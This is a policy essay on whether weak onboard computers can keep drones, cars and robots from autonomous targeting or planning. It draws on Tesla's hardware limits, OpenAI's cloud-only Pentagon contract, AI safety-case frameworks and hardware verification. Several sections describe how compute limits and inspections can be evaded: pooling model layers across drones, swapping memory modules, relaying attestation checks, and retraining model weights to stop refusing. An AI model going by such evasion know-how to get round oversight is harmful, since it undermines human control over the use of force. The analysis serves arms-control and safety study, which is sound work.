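A hypothetical $2,000 drone that hits its target half the time costs $4,000 per hit. Adding a $999 Orin NX computer would have to raise the hit rate to 75% to keep the cost per hit from rising, while a $75 guidance module would have to raise it only to 52%. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to choose the cheapest computer that can follow a target rather than pay more for one that can plan.

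This economic limit is less strict than the physical ones. Russia put Jetson Orin modules costing several hundred dollars into the cheap Molniya, presumably because it judged the extra ability worth the money. A buyer can also spread the cost of one planning computer over a group of drones, as in Scout AI's layout. With 20 drones to a vehicle, a T5000 adds $250 per drone, and it isn't destroyed along with them.

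## Evidence from driverless cars and civilian robots

Cars and humanoid robots can power much larger computers than a small drone can, and companies plan to build them by the million. Their makers also answer to customers, regulators and courts, so they have had to admit limits that an arms maker could keep secret. Tesla is the most useful case because it has used several generations of its own computer for the same task, driving a car from camera images, which comes close to an experiment on how much the hardware matters.

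### What Tesla promised and what it conceded

Tesla installed a computer called Hardware 3 in cars built between 2019 and early 2023, about 4 million of them according to Quartz (2026). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla told buyers every car had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving". The company charged up to $15,000 for the software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Owners expected an update that would let the car drive unsupervised, with nobody ready to take over.

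Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, first conceded in January 2025 that the company's Hardware 3 computer was not good enough, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* (2026). On an earnings call in April 2026, he told investors that the computer "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised (Alvarez, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, 2026). He blamed its memory bandwidth, which he said was an eighth of Hardware 4's, and called bandwidth "the choke point" for models that produce their output token by token.

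The table combines Musk's statements in April with bandwidth figures from IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) and a date for the AI5 chip from 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

| Computer | Dates | Memory bandwidth per chip | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 | Cars from 2019 to early 2023 | 68 GB/s advertised, about 28 GB/s in practice | Supervised FSD only |
| Hardware 4 (AI4) | Cars since 2023 | 224 GB/s | Supervised FSD in customers' cars, and driverless taxis |
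| AI4 Plus | Planned for mid-2027 | About 10% more than Hardware 4 | Cars, with memory doubled to 32 GB per chip |
| AI5 | Planned for the second quarter of 2027 | – | Humanoid robots and data centres first |

A car has to react many times a second, so bandwidth limits the size of the model it can use:

largest model (bytes) ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ runs per second

Suppose the model runs 20 times a second. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) then moves 1.5 metres between decisions. At that rate, a Hardware 3 chip could read at most 1.4 GB per run, or 1.4 billion parameters at 8 bits each, and a Hardware 4 chip could read at most 11.2 billion. If the older chip ran a model with 11.2 billion parameters, each decision would take at least 0.4 seconds, and the car would travel 12 metres in that time. Tesla keeps the real sizes of its models secret, but at any decision rate the newer chip can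 read eight times as many parameters per run as the older one.

### A flaw in the chip

Part of this gap was apparently a mistake. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that Hardware 4 should have had three times the bandwidth of Hardware 3, not eight. IT之家 reports that he blamed a third-party design inside the chip's network controller, without naming the supplier or saying when Tesla found the problem. The outlet itself estimates Hardware 3's bandwidth at 28 GB/s, which is an eighth of Hardware 4's 224 GB/s and about 40% of what Tesla advertised in 2019.

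Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, points out that no independent source has confirmed the bandwidth figures. If they are right, anyone who relied on the published specification would have overestimated the computer's capability for seven years. A chip that worked as designed could have run a model about 2.4 times as large. It is hard to say whether that would have been enough for unsupervised driving, which even Hardware 4 doesn't yet offer to ordinary owners.

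Cars with Hardware 4 also have newer cameras, so comparing them with older cars doesn't fully isolate the effect of the computer. Musk said that an upgrade would have to replace both the computer and the cameras. He supported his claim with the bandwidth ratio and gave no rates of crashes or driver interventions for either computer. Still, the April admission is fairly credible because it hurt Tesla. Owners were already suing over the promise, and they could now quote Musk in support of their case. The December explanation deserves more caution because it shifts some of the blame to a supplier.

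### New software on the old computer

Hardware 3 gained new functions despite its limited computing power. In June 2026 Tesla released FSD v14 Lite, which it distilled from the software for Hardware 4. 互联网的那点事 (2026), in *特斯拉发布v14 Lite，HW3车辆实现FSD功能升级*, reposted the release notes, in which Tesla explains that the Hardware 3 model learned to handle traffic with the larger model as its guide. The update added parking, reversing and a choice of where to stop, and it brought smoother steering and fewer false braking events. Older Model S and Model X cars, which had remained on version 12, received it in October without the parking functions, according to Schock (2026), in *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X*.

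The FSD v14 Lite update may be straining Tesla's older hardware. *Tesla FSD v14 Lite eski araçları zorluyor* (Küstür, 2026) reports more complaints from owners about overheating and failed computers after the update. One owner said the software drove over a log at 32 miles per hour without stopping (Lambert, 2026, *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*). Neither report gives a failure rate, and a larger model might have hit the log too.

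Tesla's plans for replacing the computers have shrunk over the year. In April Musk proposed small factories in big cities to swap computers and cameras. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that in October the company skipped a shareholder's question about free upgrades but answered others with fewer votes. In December Musk agreed to let owners transfer their FSD package to a new car or get a discount, but he gave no terms. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, found that Tesla's website still listed the transfer programme as having ended on 31 March. Schock concludes that the retrofit is practically ruled out.

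A compute limit in a car can last about as long as the car, because replacing the computers in millions of cars costs more than the maker wants to pay. A one-way attack drone flies only once, and its maker can fit a better chip in the next batch, so old hardware would probably limit a stock of these drones for months rather than a decade.

Driving also remained hard with more bandwidth. Tesla's taxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of September 2026 (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). Customers with Hardware 4, however, still have to supervise their cars. In April Musk guessed that this would change for some of them in the last quarter of 2026, but by October Tesla's head of AI put the date at around the second quarter of 2027.

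### Large models off the vehicle, small ones on board

IT之家's *特斯拉重启HW3车型FSD v14 Lite推送，新增多项功能* (2026) describes v14 Lite, Tesla's software for the old computer, as a distilled version of v14, and v14 as a slimmed version of the software for the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi. In this way, one expensive round of training can produce software for several sizes of computer.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, works similarly. In December 2025 it described training large teacher models in data centres, then distilling them into smaller student models. One student model drives the car in real time. Others help to simulate traffic and grade the car's driving, and the results go back into training. Unlike Tesla's cars, Waymo's also carry laser scanners and radar, so they don't have to work out every distance from camera images.

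Distillation works best on narrow, repeated tasks, and driving suits it because the same situations recur millions of times. Tesla has not published what v14 Lite lost, but it most likely handles rare situations less well, and whether a car can operate without a driver depends on how it handles them.

### When the car is unsure

Waymo's cars can also get help from a remote worker. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, it sends the worker camera views and a question. The worker can answer or suggest a path, but the car's own software keeps control throughout and can reject the suggestion.

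This arrangement failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from staff. So many requests came at once that the staff fell behind. Cars stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

Tesla's taxis get stuck too. Musk said in April that the cars were programmed for maximum safety and could become "paranoid", for instance about crossing a railway. In one case, a dozen or more queued in a left-turn lane in Austin behind a bus that a Waymo had hit, waiting for the bus to move. A Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't move it when it gets stuck. Staff currently move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and Tesla has not finished the software that would let an owner do it, according to Modern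 Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

A driver stuck behind that bus would have seen that it was not going to move, then backed up and found another way. The companies bring in people for this kind of small, open-ended planning. Musk is probably right that a Tesla needs no phone signal to drive safely, because it can stop, but it may well need one to finish the trip.

A jammed taxi would therefore wait, unlike an attack drone whose makers have told it to carry on.

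### Robots that work without a link

Google DeepMind has released both cloud and onboard versions of a robot model. The cloud version, Gemini Robotics, is a vision-language-action model from March 2025. It ran mostly in a data centre, and a small program on the robot turned its output into movements. The remote part responded in under 160 milliseconds, and the whole loop took about 250. Each response contained several movements, so the robot could still make 50 a second.

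In June 2025 Google released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that runs entirely on the robot. In Google's own tests it was worse than the cloud version at following instructions and handling unfamiliar objects, but better than the best earlier model that could run locally. Developers could teach it a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. A robot that has to deal with whatever it finds loses more by going without the cloud than a robot that does one job in one place, which may lose little.

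The onboard version loses a safety check as well as some skill. Google advised developers to screen instructions through a separate cloud service and to leave limits on force and collisions to the robot's low-level controllers. A disconnected robot can still fold a shirt or pick up a knife, but nothing outside it screens its instructions.

In February 2025 the Californian company Figure announced Helix, a model for its humanoid robots that also runs fully on board. A 7-billion-parameter model interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a smaller one, with 80 million parameters, sets the robot's movements 200 times a second. Figure showed two robots putting away groceries they had not seen before. The company's evidence was mostly video, which has the same weakness as an arms maker's demonstration.

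Musk described a similar division for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. He said it needs enough local intelligence to keep doing useful work when it loses its connection. A larger model, Grok, would give it instructions, and Optimus could work for several hours between them. This is still a plan, and Tesla doesn't expect to produce the robot at scale until around the fourth quarter of 2027. Musk said that AI5 would go into Optimus before cars because he expects Hardware 4 to be enough for driving. This suggests Tesla thinks general physical work needs more onboard computing than driving does, although Musk did not give that as the reason.

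So even a company that can install large onboard computers plans to leave broad goals to a bigger model elsewhere, as Scout AI did with Fury.

### Why a weapon can use less than a car

A drone may be able to attack with a computer similar to Hardware 3, even if Hardware 3 can't drive a car safely. By the 28 GB/s estimate, a Jetson Orin NX reads memory nearly four times as fast as a Hardware 3 chip. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a module from the same Orin family. Its computer may have been better than the one in 4 million Teslas, and it still flew into a building. The people launching these drones kept using them despite a failure that would disqualify a driverless car.

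The difference lies in how sure the machine has to be before it acts. A user who weighs only gains and losses should attack when the chance of having the right target exceeds:

required confidence = cost of a wrong attack ÷ (cost of a wrong attack + gain from a right one)

If a $2,000 drone could destroy a $100,000 truck, a successful strike would bring a net gain of $98,000. A user who counts only the lost drone as the cost of a mistake would need just 2% confidence in the target to strike. A user who expected a mistake to kill a civilian, and counted that as a loss of $10 million, would need 99%. So a detector that is good enough for the first user could be useless to the second, even on the same chip.

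Proving that a driverless car is good enough also takes far more evidence than proving that a military drone is. American drivers have roughly one road death per 130 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need about 400 million kilometres without a death, and Tesla's driverless taxis had covered less than 1% of that by September. An army can measure a drone's hit rate to within ten percentage points with about 100 launches.

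Some of the evidence from cars carries over to weapons, including the limit that memory bandwidth sets and the gains from distillation. Cars also work among pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans, as a drone in a town would. But recognizing that a person is about to step into the road is a different skill from recognizing a soldier, and training on traffic data doesn't give a model the second skill. Cars also provide little evidence about open-ended planning, since a passenger chooses the destination.

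The limit on Hardware 3 would matter most to someone trying to build a weapon that avoids hitting the wrong target. A drone that fired only when it could identify its target as reliably as a driverless car must identify an empty road might well need a car's computer, or a better one, and a small quadcopter could not carry that computer far.

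## Whether a compute limit can support a safety argument

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, argues that the military cannot use these models to power fully autonomous weapons because the contract covers only models running in the cloud, and such weapons "would require edge deployment".

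### OpenAI's cloud-only contract

OpenAI listed three other safeguards. The company keeps control of its "safety stack", the software around a model that screens requests and answers, including classifiers that flag forbidden uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government's users. The contract also says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

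That last clause may forbid very little. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that the Pentagon's directive bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons and calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The clause has no effect where no rule requires a human decision. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, so the update to the directive ordered in June should not loosen the contract's terms. The extra contract wording OpenAI announced on 2 March dealt only with surveillance.

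Anthropic had already turned down a similar arrangement. According to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, someone suggested during the talks that the Pentagon could promise to keep Anthropic's models in the cloud, where they might prepare intelligence before an operation but would make no decisions to kill. Anthropic reasoned that the boundary between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient", because networks of drones can include cloud data centres and armed forces will want as much contact with the best models as they can get. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the article, adds that the Pentagon's cloud programme aims partly to move computing closer to the fighting. The Atlantic's account of Anthropic's reasoning rests on one unnamed source.

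Anthropic's public objection to fully autonomous weapons doesn't depend on where the model runs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" for them. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that the company offered its model Claude for the Pentagon's $100 million swarm contest, to translate spoken orders and coordinate the drones. The safeguard in the proposal, which did not win, was a limit on the model's role. No AI would have chosen targets, and people could have monitored and stopped the system.

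A cloud model can also do everything except the final step, an objection The Verge made and Transformer quotes. Suppose a model in a data centre analyses a week of surveillance images, picks out a fuel depot, chooses a route and a time, and sends a drone the coordinates with an instruction to hit any tanker there. The drone's small detector only has to recognise a tanker. If nobody reviews the plan, the weapon is autonomous under the American definition, even though the large model does not run on the drone.

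In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says that users of Maven, Palantir's software for helping the military find targets, have tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and liked them. This shows that a model in the cloud can be closely involved in the process that leads to a strike, though it doesn't show that anyone has removed the human decision.

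### What cloud hosting protects

Cloud hosting gives OpenAI control that it would lose if it handed over the model. Every request passes through OpenAI's safety software, so the company can refuse requests and update its classifiers. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Someone who holds a copy of the model can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer will probably never find out.

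OpenAI can also inspect a weapon's requests whenever the weapon is getting help from the large model, because both require the link. If the link fails, OpenAI can't monitor the weapon, but the weapon can't use the model either. The exception is a plan that the drone has already stored, which OpenAI can't withdraw.

The monitoring's effectiveness is less certain. A source told The Verge that a classifier could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack. The contract also lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, who asks which provision takes precedence if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. The answer depends on unpublished contract language.

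Contract records released in September 2026 made this question more pressing. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. One document, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, requires "OpenAI Mission Models" that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates".

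OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The classified-network agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text. The Pentagon at least asked for a model that would seldom refuse, but outsiders can't check what it got.

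Other suppliers need not follow OpenAI's terms, and one developer's promise to stay in the cloud does not keep capable models off weapons if another will supply them. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified systems. US Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) objects that the Pentagon disclosed almost nothing about what the agreements contain. One of the eight companies, Nvidia, sells Jetson modules and makes models small enough to run on them.

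### Capability-limit arguments in safety cases

OpenAI's claim resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries and notes that a safety case must stay valid from the start of development until the system leaves service.

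*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four kinds. Inability means the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Control means outside measures would stop the system from causing one. Trustworthiness means the system could cause one but reliably won't. Deference means credible AI advisers vouch for the system's safety.

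Capability-limit arguments belong to the first kind, and Clymer and colleagues set out what one has to show. For a drone, the steps might go like this:

1. A team of testers lists ways the drone could do serious harm by planning for itself, such as cutting off a town's supplies.
2. The testers design simpler "proxy tasks" that any drone capable of this would pass, such as finding a convoy in a simulated road network after it changes route.
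3. The drone's model fails these tasks even after developers train it on demonstrations of how to do them.
4. The developers show that this training would have brought out the skill if the model had it.
5. The model stays incapable for the whole "deployment window", the period that the safety case covers.
6. The testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who might misuse the drone.

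The sixth step is hard to establish because users can make a model more capable by adding software around it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through a similar chain for cyberattacks, and adds that the developer must explain why the test results are enough to prove that the model cannot do each task.

A compute limit fits this scheme badly. Clymer and colleagues require that a system be unable to cause the harm even if someone gives it plenty of computing power on unmonitored servers. A weak 4-billion-parameter model might meet that standard, but a powerful model that is merely too big to run on a drone does not, because it could do the harm on a bigger computer. For the powerful model, the compute limit is a control measure, and the developer has to show that nobody can get around it.

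It also matters whether the claim is about a model or a machine. Testers can check the claim that a particular model cannot plan an attack. The claim that a drone cannot run such a model is broader, because it covers every model that anyone might install, including those that don't exist yet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Traditional engineers could approve a fixed design, but an AI system's abilities can change when someone retrains it or a supplier updates the model.

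*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to argue that models were unable to cause serious harm, and warned that developers would need other arguments once their models became capable enough. Inability arguments may hold somewhat longer for models running on edge devices than for those in data centres, because the best small models trail the frontier by months.

### What the argument has to assume

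To conclude that a machine is safe because its computer is weak, someone has to assume four things:

- The dangerous task requires a large model.
- That model cannot run on the machine's own computer.
- No link supplies the machine with the model's output.
- All of this stays true until the machine leaves service.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a reviewer gave each premise a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%.

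The argument fails for autonomous engagement because the task does not require a large model, as the Swedish demonstration and the strike in Zaporizhzhia suggest. Restricting weapons to weaker computers would not make the argument work either, since the Harpy was already seeking out radars on its own in the early 1990s.

A drone with a weak computer may be unable to choose targets well enough to attack lawfully among civilians. That is a reason to call it dangerous, since people have launched such drones despite their poor performance.

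Open-ended planning is a better candidate for a capability that a compute limit might prevent, because small distilled models have performed far worse on varied agent tasks than the larger models they were trained to imitate. But nobody has established how small a model can be and still do such planning, and the failures of today's small models don't establish the minimum compute a better model would need.

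Small models also do surprisingly well on subjects that developers train them for. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The model takes up about 13 GB, so it would only just fit on a 16 GB module. The researchers compared it with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading cloud model, on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The small model was significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two.

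The other seven comparisons were ties, but a tie does not show that the two models are equally accurate. On cyber operations at medium effort, the small model made 39% more errors than GPT-5, which counted as a tie because, with only 142 questions, the difference could have been chance. The tests came from the company that sells the small model, which keeps them secret, and another AI model graded the answers. Most importantly, answering a question about infantry doctrine is much easier than running an operation for several days. The study undermines the assumption that military knowledge requires a large model, but it leaves open whether planning requires one.

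Cloud-only safeguards such as OpenAI's classifiers also cannot inspect a model that runs offline on someone else's laptop. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) describes considerable interest in open-weight models among the American armed forces and their contractors, because the models work offline and users can customise them.

The second assumption holds for a hand-launched quadcopter with a 16 GB module but fails for a ground vehicle with a T5000. A safety case covering all "drones, robots and vehicles" would therefore be false, and one for a particular drone would have to rule out a heavier version with a better module.

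The safety argument requires that the machine receive no useful plan at any point, including before launch. This assumption about links is harder to defend than it looks, because even a slow or usually jammed radio link can deliver a short written plan. A long-range drone with 1,000 stored waypoints carries the results of planning that its own computer could not have done.

The compute limit can prevent a drone from replanning after it loses contact. The drone can still follow its route but will have trouble choosing a new goal when the old one disappears. This is a real restriction on machines that operate alone for days, and for small aircraft it is probably the most that the argument can establish today.

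### Working out an expiry date

The last assumption is about time. If small models keep improving at a steady rate, the protection runs out after:

months left = halving time × log₂(memory needed ÷ memory available)

The halving time is how many months it takes for the smallest model with a given skill to shrink by half. Suppose the smallest model that can plan well enough is the mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, which needs 60 GB at 4 bits. A 16 GB module has about 12 GB to spare, so the model would have to shrink to a fifth of its size, which takes 2.3 halvings. That is about 8 months if each halving takes 3.5 months, roughly the rate of the densing law, and 14 months if each takes 6.

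| Memory needed ÷ memory available | Months left if size halves every 3.5 months | Months left if size halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 14 |
| 20 | 15 | 26 |
| 100 | 23 | 40 |

Even a hundredfold shortage of computing lasts only two to three years on these assumptions. By the same formula, a safety case for drones that an army plans to store for three years would need them to start with a 64-fold shortage if model size halves every 6 months, or about a 1,200-fold shortage if it halves every 3.5 months. A vehicle with a ten-year life would need a millionfold shortage even at the slower rate. Such a trend is unlikely to continue for ten years, but anyone who relies on it stopping should have a reason to expect that it will.

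The calculation is most sensitive to the halving time. If the true shortage is tenfold instead of fivefold, the date moves by only one halving, or 3.5 to 6 months. But if the halving time is 12 months, the margin lasts 28 months instead of 8 or 14. The densing law comes from short text benchmarks, and nobody has measured a halving time for long missions in unfamiliar places. It could well be longer for those missions, since small models lag far behind on agent tasks.

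Other developments could bring the date forward. If models still work when stored at 2.5 bits per parameter, as one did on software engineering tasks, the 60 GB model would need only 37.5 GB. The margin would then shrink to about 6 months at the faster rate and 10 months at the slower one. New modules may also have more memory, although the 2026 shortage has made that less likely for cheap drones in the short term.

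In the earlier comparison, three of the better small models matched frontier models from 5 to 17 months earlier on tests of science and general knowledge. This result is broadly consistent with a margin of 8 to 14 months but doesn't confirm it, because the tests didn't involve a machine or planning.

Small models gain rare factual knowledge much more slowly than they gain reasoning ability. In Li's fit, a model five times larger scores about 11 percentage points higher on questions about obscure facts. If small models improve by 0.13 points a month, the central estimate, they would need about seven years to close that gap. At the top of the confidence interval they would need almost three years, and at the bottom they would never close it. A safety case based on missing knowledge would therefore last much longer than one based on weak reasoning.

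It would also be easier to defeat, because an owner can store reference material on board or train the model on the relevant documents, as FitzGerald and colleagues did. Their training caused a statistically significant loss in only one of 18 comparisons on general tests.

A compute limit could still play a part in a safety case for a small aircraft if the case expired well before the calculated date. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and withdraw approval when it doesn't. The obvious time to recheck is when any open-weight model that fits in the drone's memory is released. Testers would train the model on the proxy tasks, and if it passed, the argument would fail for every drone of that type, including those in storage. Testers would also have to confirm that each drone still carried the module its owner had declared, which is difficult.

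### Pooling computers

The calculation so far treats each machine in isolation. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assess whole collections of AI systems, because systems that are harmless alone may cause harm together. This is important for drones that fly in groups.

Five drones with 16 GB modules have about 60 GB of spare memory between them. That is enough to hold the model that was too large for a single drone, so pooling would eliminate the whole margin immediately. Each drone would store a fifth of the model's layers, do its share of the calculation for each token and pass the intermediate result to the next drone.

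A mixture-of-experts model of this size might send a few thousand numbers, or around 50 kilobits, at each hop. Over a 10-megabit radio with a delay of 10 milliseconds, a hop takes about 15 milliseconds. Five hops take 75 milliseconds and reading the active parameters takes another 24, so the group could produce about 10 tokens per second, or a 200-token plan in 20 seconds. These estimates are based on specifications, and real software would be slower, but the group could circle or land while it waited.

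Such a group would be easy to disrupt. If one drone crashed, the others would lose a fifth of the model and could not continue without a replacement. A spare drone with a copy of the model on its solid-state drive could load the missing part in about two seconds. Jamming the short links would also stop the planning.

Scout AI's layout puts the large model in a nearby vehicle, which is simpler and more robust. A safety case based on weak computers would therefore have to cover every machine within radio range, not just the one carrying the explosive. If a drone is sold on its own to anyone who wants it, the maker can't know what those other machines will be.

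### Less room for onboard safeguards

A tight limit can also make a machine more dangerous, because on a small module the software that checks the machine's decisions competes for memory and processing time with the software that makes them. With 12 GB to spare, a developer could install one planner with 24 billion parameters, or a planner with 12 billion and a separate checking model of the same size. In a data centre, the developer could use more chips instead of shrinking the planner.

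For weapons the trade-off is worse, because the attack needs so little computing. If a treaty capped a drone's memory at 1 GB, a detector that finds trucks would fit easily. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters would fill the memory at 4 bits per parameter, leaving no room for camera images or the operating system. The drone could therefore still attack a truck, but it could not use the vision-language model to check more carefully for children nearby.

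Raising the limit also adds risk, because the extra computing does not have to go to safeguards. A module that can run a checking model can also run a larger planner, and the owner can swap one for the other with a software update. To keep small drones careful in choosing targets but incapable of planning, the limit must allow enough computing for a checking model but too little for a planner. Such a limit may exist for some drones at present, since describing a scene takes a much smaller model than planning a campaign, but it will disappear if planners keep shrinking.

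Some safeguards need hardly any computing. The microcontroller that keeps a drone level can also compare its position with a permitted area, disarm it after a set time, or make it break off when it loses contact. A second small detector, trained to recognise ambulances, adds a few megabytes. These measures can't determine whether a person is surrendering, but they limit where and for how long a drone can do harm by mistake, and they fit on the cheapest computer in this comparison.

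## How a compute limit could be verified

Anyone who relies on a drone's weak computer to limit its autonomy has to establish which processor and memory the drone carries, what software it runs, what links it has to other computers, and that none of these will change after the check.

A compute limit is easier for a buyer to verify than for a treaty partner. A city that buys delivery robots can require access in the contract, open every unit and keep the keys that authorise software updates. A treaty partner gets only a few visits to inspect the equipment of an army that may want to cheat, and that has good reasons to hide its software even if it is complying.

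### Opening the machine

An inspector can take off the cover and read the markings on the module. Nvidia solders a Jetson's memory chips to the module, so an owner can't easily add more. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposed a cruder check for military drones, in which inspectors look only for specialised AI chips. If the part of the drone that releases weapons has no such chip and no wire to one, AI probably doesn't control it.

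Mittelsteadt recommended this only as a first pass, because an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. Mittelsteadt also suggested that regulators need not worry much about a drone too slow to be a real threat. That is less reassuring now, because the Swedish drone that chose and pursued a vehicle used a detector with about 3 million parameters, and an ordinary processor can run one that small on several images a second.

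No inspector can open every drone in a large fleet, but a random sample goes a long way:

chance of missing every altered drone = (1 − share altered)^(number opened)

If 5% of the drones carry a forbidden module, an inspector who opens 59 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the inspector has to open 299 for the same chance. The sample does not cover drones in a depot that the owner never declared.

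After an inspection, a technician can double a drone's memory in minutes by swapping its Orin Nano 8GB module for an Orin NX 16GB, which fits the same socket. An inspector could tell from a seal over the socket that someone had opened it, but only at the next inspection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that the science of physical defences against tampering is much less established than cryptography.

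### Signed software and attestation

With secure start-up, the owner burns the fingerprint of a cryptographic key into the processor, which then runs only start-up software with a matching signature. This protects a buyer well against thieves and hackers but gives a treaty partner little assurance, because the army that owns the drone also holds the key and can sign new software at any time.

Attestation lets an outside inspector check which software a machine started with. The chip's maker gives the chip a secret key at the factory. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of its software, a short code that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number together with the hash. The inspector then compares the hash with that of an approved version. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't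 replay an old answer.

A correct answer shows that a genuine chip somewhere started with the approved software. The chip might be in a workshop, with the drone relaying the questions to it, or the drone might carry a second computer that the check doesn't cover. The owner might also have extracted the key. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security designs to be inadequate for international use, because their makers planned for weaker attackers and rushed new chips to market.

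A hash doesn't reveal what the software does either, so someone has to inspect the approved version first. Armies would probably not agree to show all of it. Mittelsteadt suggests showing inspectors only the parts that control the use of force and tracing where their commands come from. A small program, called the checkpoint, could accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but take the order to fire only from a human's console. If a command to fire could come from a part that inspectors aren't allowed to see, they would have to assume that an AI could send it.

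The checkpoint works best on a machine that fires a gun or drops a bomb. A one-way attack drone attacks by flying into its target, so the software that steers it also carries out the attack. The checkpoint could still control the fuse, but on a drone without a communications link, a person would have to arm the fuse before launch.

### Timing a device of known speed

An older method, developed in the early 2000s for small sensors, needs no security chip. The inspector fills the device's memory with random data, then asks the device to compute a checksum by reading that data in an unpredictable order. A device that keeps something else in memory must fetch the missing data from elsewhere, so its answer comes late. An 8 GB module with 102 GB/s of bandwidth can read its whole memory in 0.08 seconds. If it were hiding a 4 GB model, it would have to read 4 GB of the inspector's data from a solid-state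 drive, adding about half a second. The owner could instead leave the model on the drive during the test, so the inspector would have to check the drive too.

Timing a device's responses works only if the inspector already knows how fast the device is, which is the very thing in doubt under a compute limit. A fast computer can delay its answers, and a module with 16 GB of memory can behave as if it had 8 GB. Timing can prove that a machine has at least a certain capacity but not that it has no more, so someone still has to open the case to verify the limit.

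### One module, many jobs

Even a perfect record of the hardware would not show what it is used for, because the same module can navigate, compress video and select targets. The small YOLOv7 detector needs roughly 1% of an Orin Nano's processing speed. The load from video compression or terrain matching could easily vary by more than that from minute to minute, so a count of operations per second would not show whether the detector was running.

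It would also not reveal what the detector was trained to find. A farm drone's model for finding cattle and a weapon's model for finding soldiers can have the same design, do the same number of calculations, and differ only in their stored parameters. This is a problem for another of Mittelsteadt's proposals, a monitor that measures the faint radiation from a drone's electronics and raises an alarm when the pattern changes, because swapping one set of parameters for another might change the pattern very little.

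Replacing the software is even faster than replacing the module. At 8 bits per parameter, the small detector is about 6 MB, which the 5G link in the Turkish trial could upload in 9 seconds. Lawfare, an American legal and security publication, points out that lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. As Mittelsteadt puts it, inspections "only offer certainty in the very short term".

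### Removing the radio

An inspector can check that a drone has no radio and fill its empty connectors with resin, because a mobile modem that plugs into a spare port weighs only a few tens of grams. A satellite-positioning receiver is also a radio. Monitoring the airwaves is a weaker check, because it detects transmitters but not radios that only receive.

Removing the radio stops a drone from using large remote models after launch and from pooling memory with nearby drones by radio. Someone could still load a finished plan by cable before launch. Removing the radio also makes the drone less safe in another way, because nobody can call it back.

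### Records for a later audit

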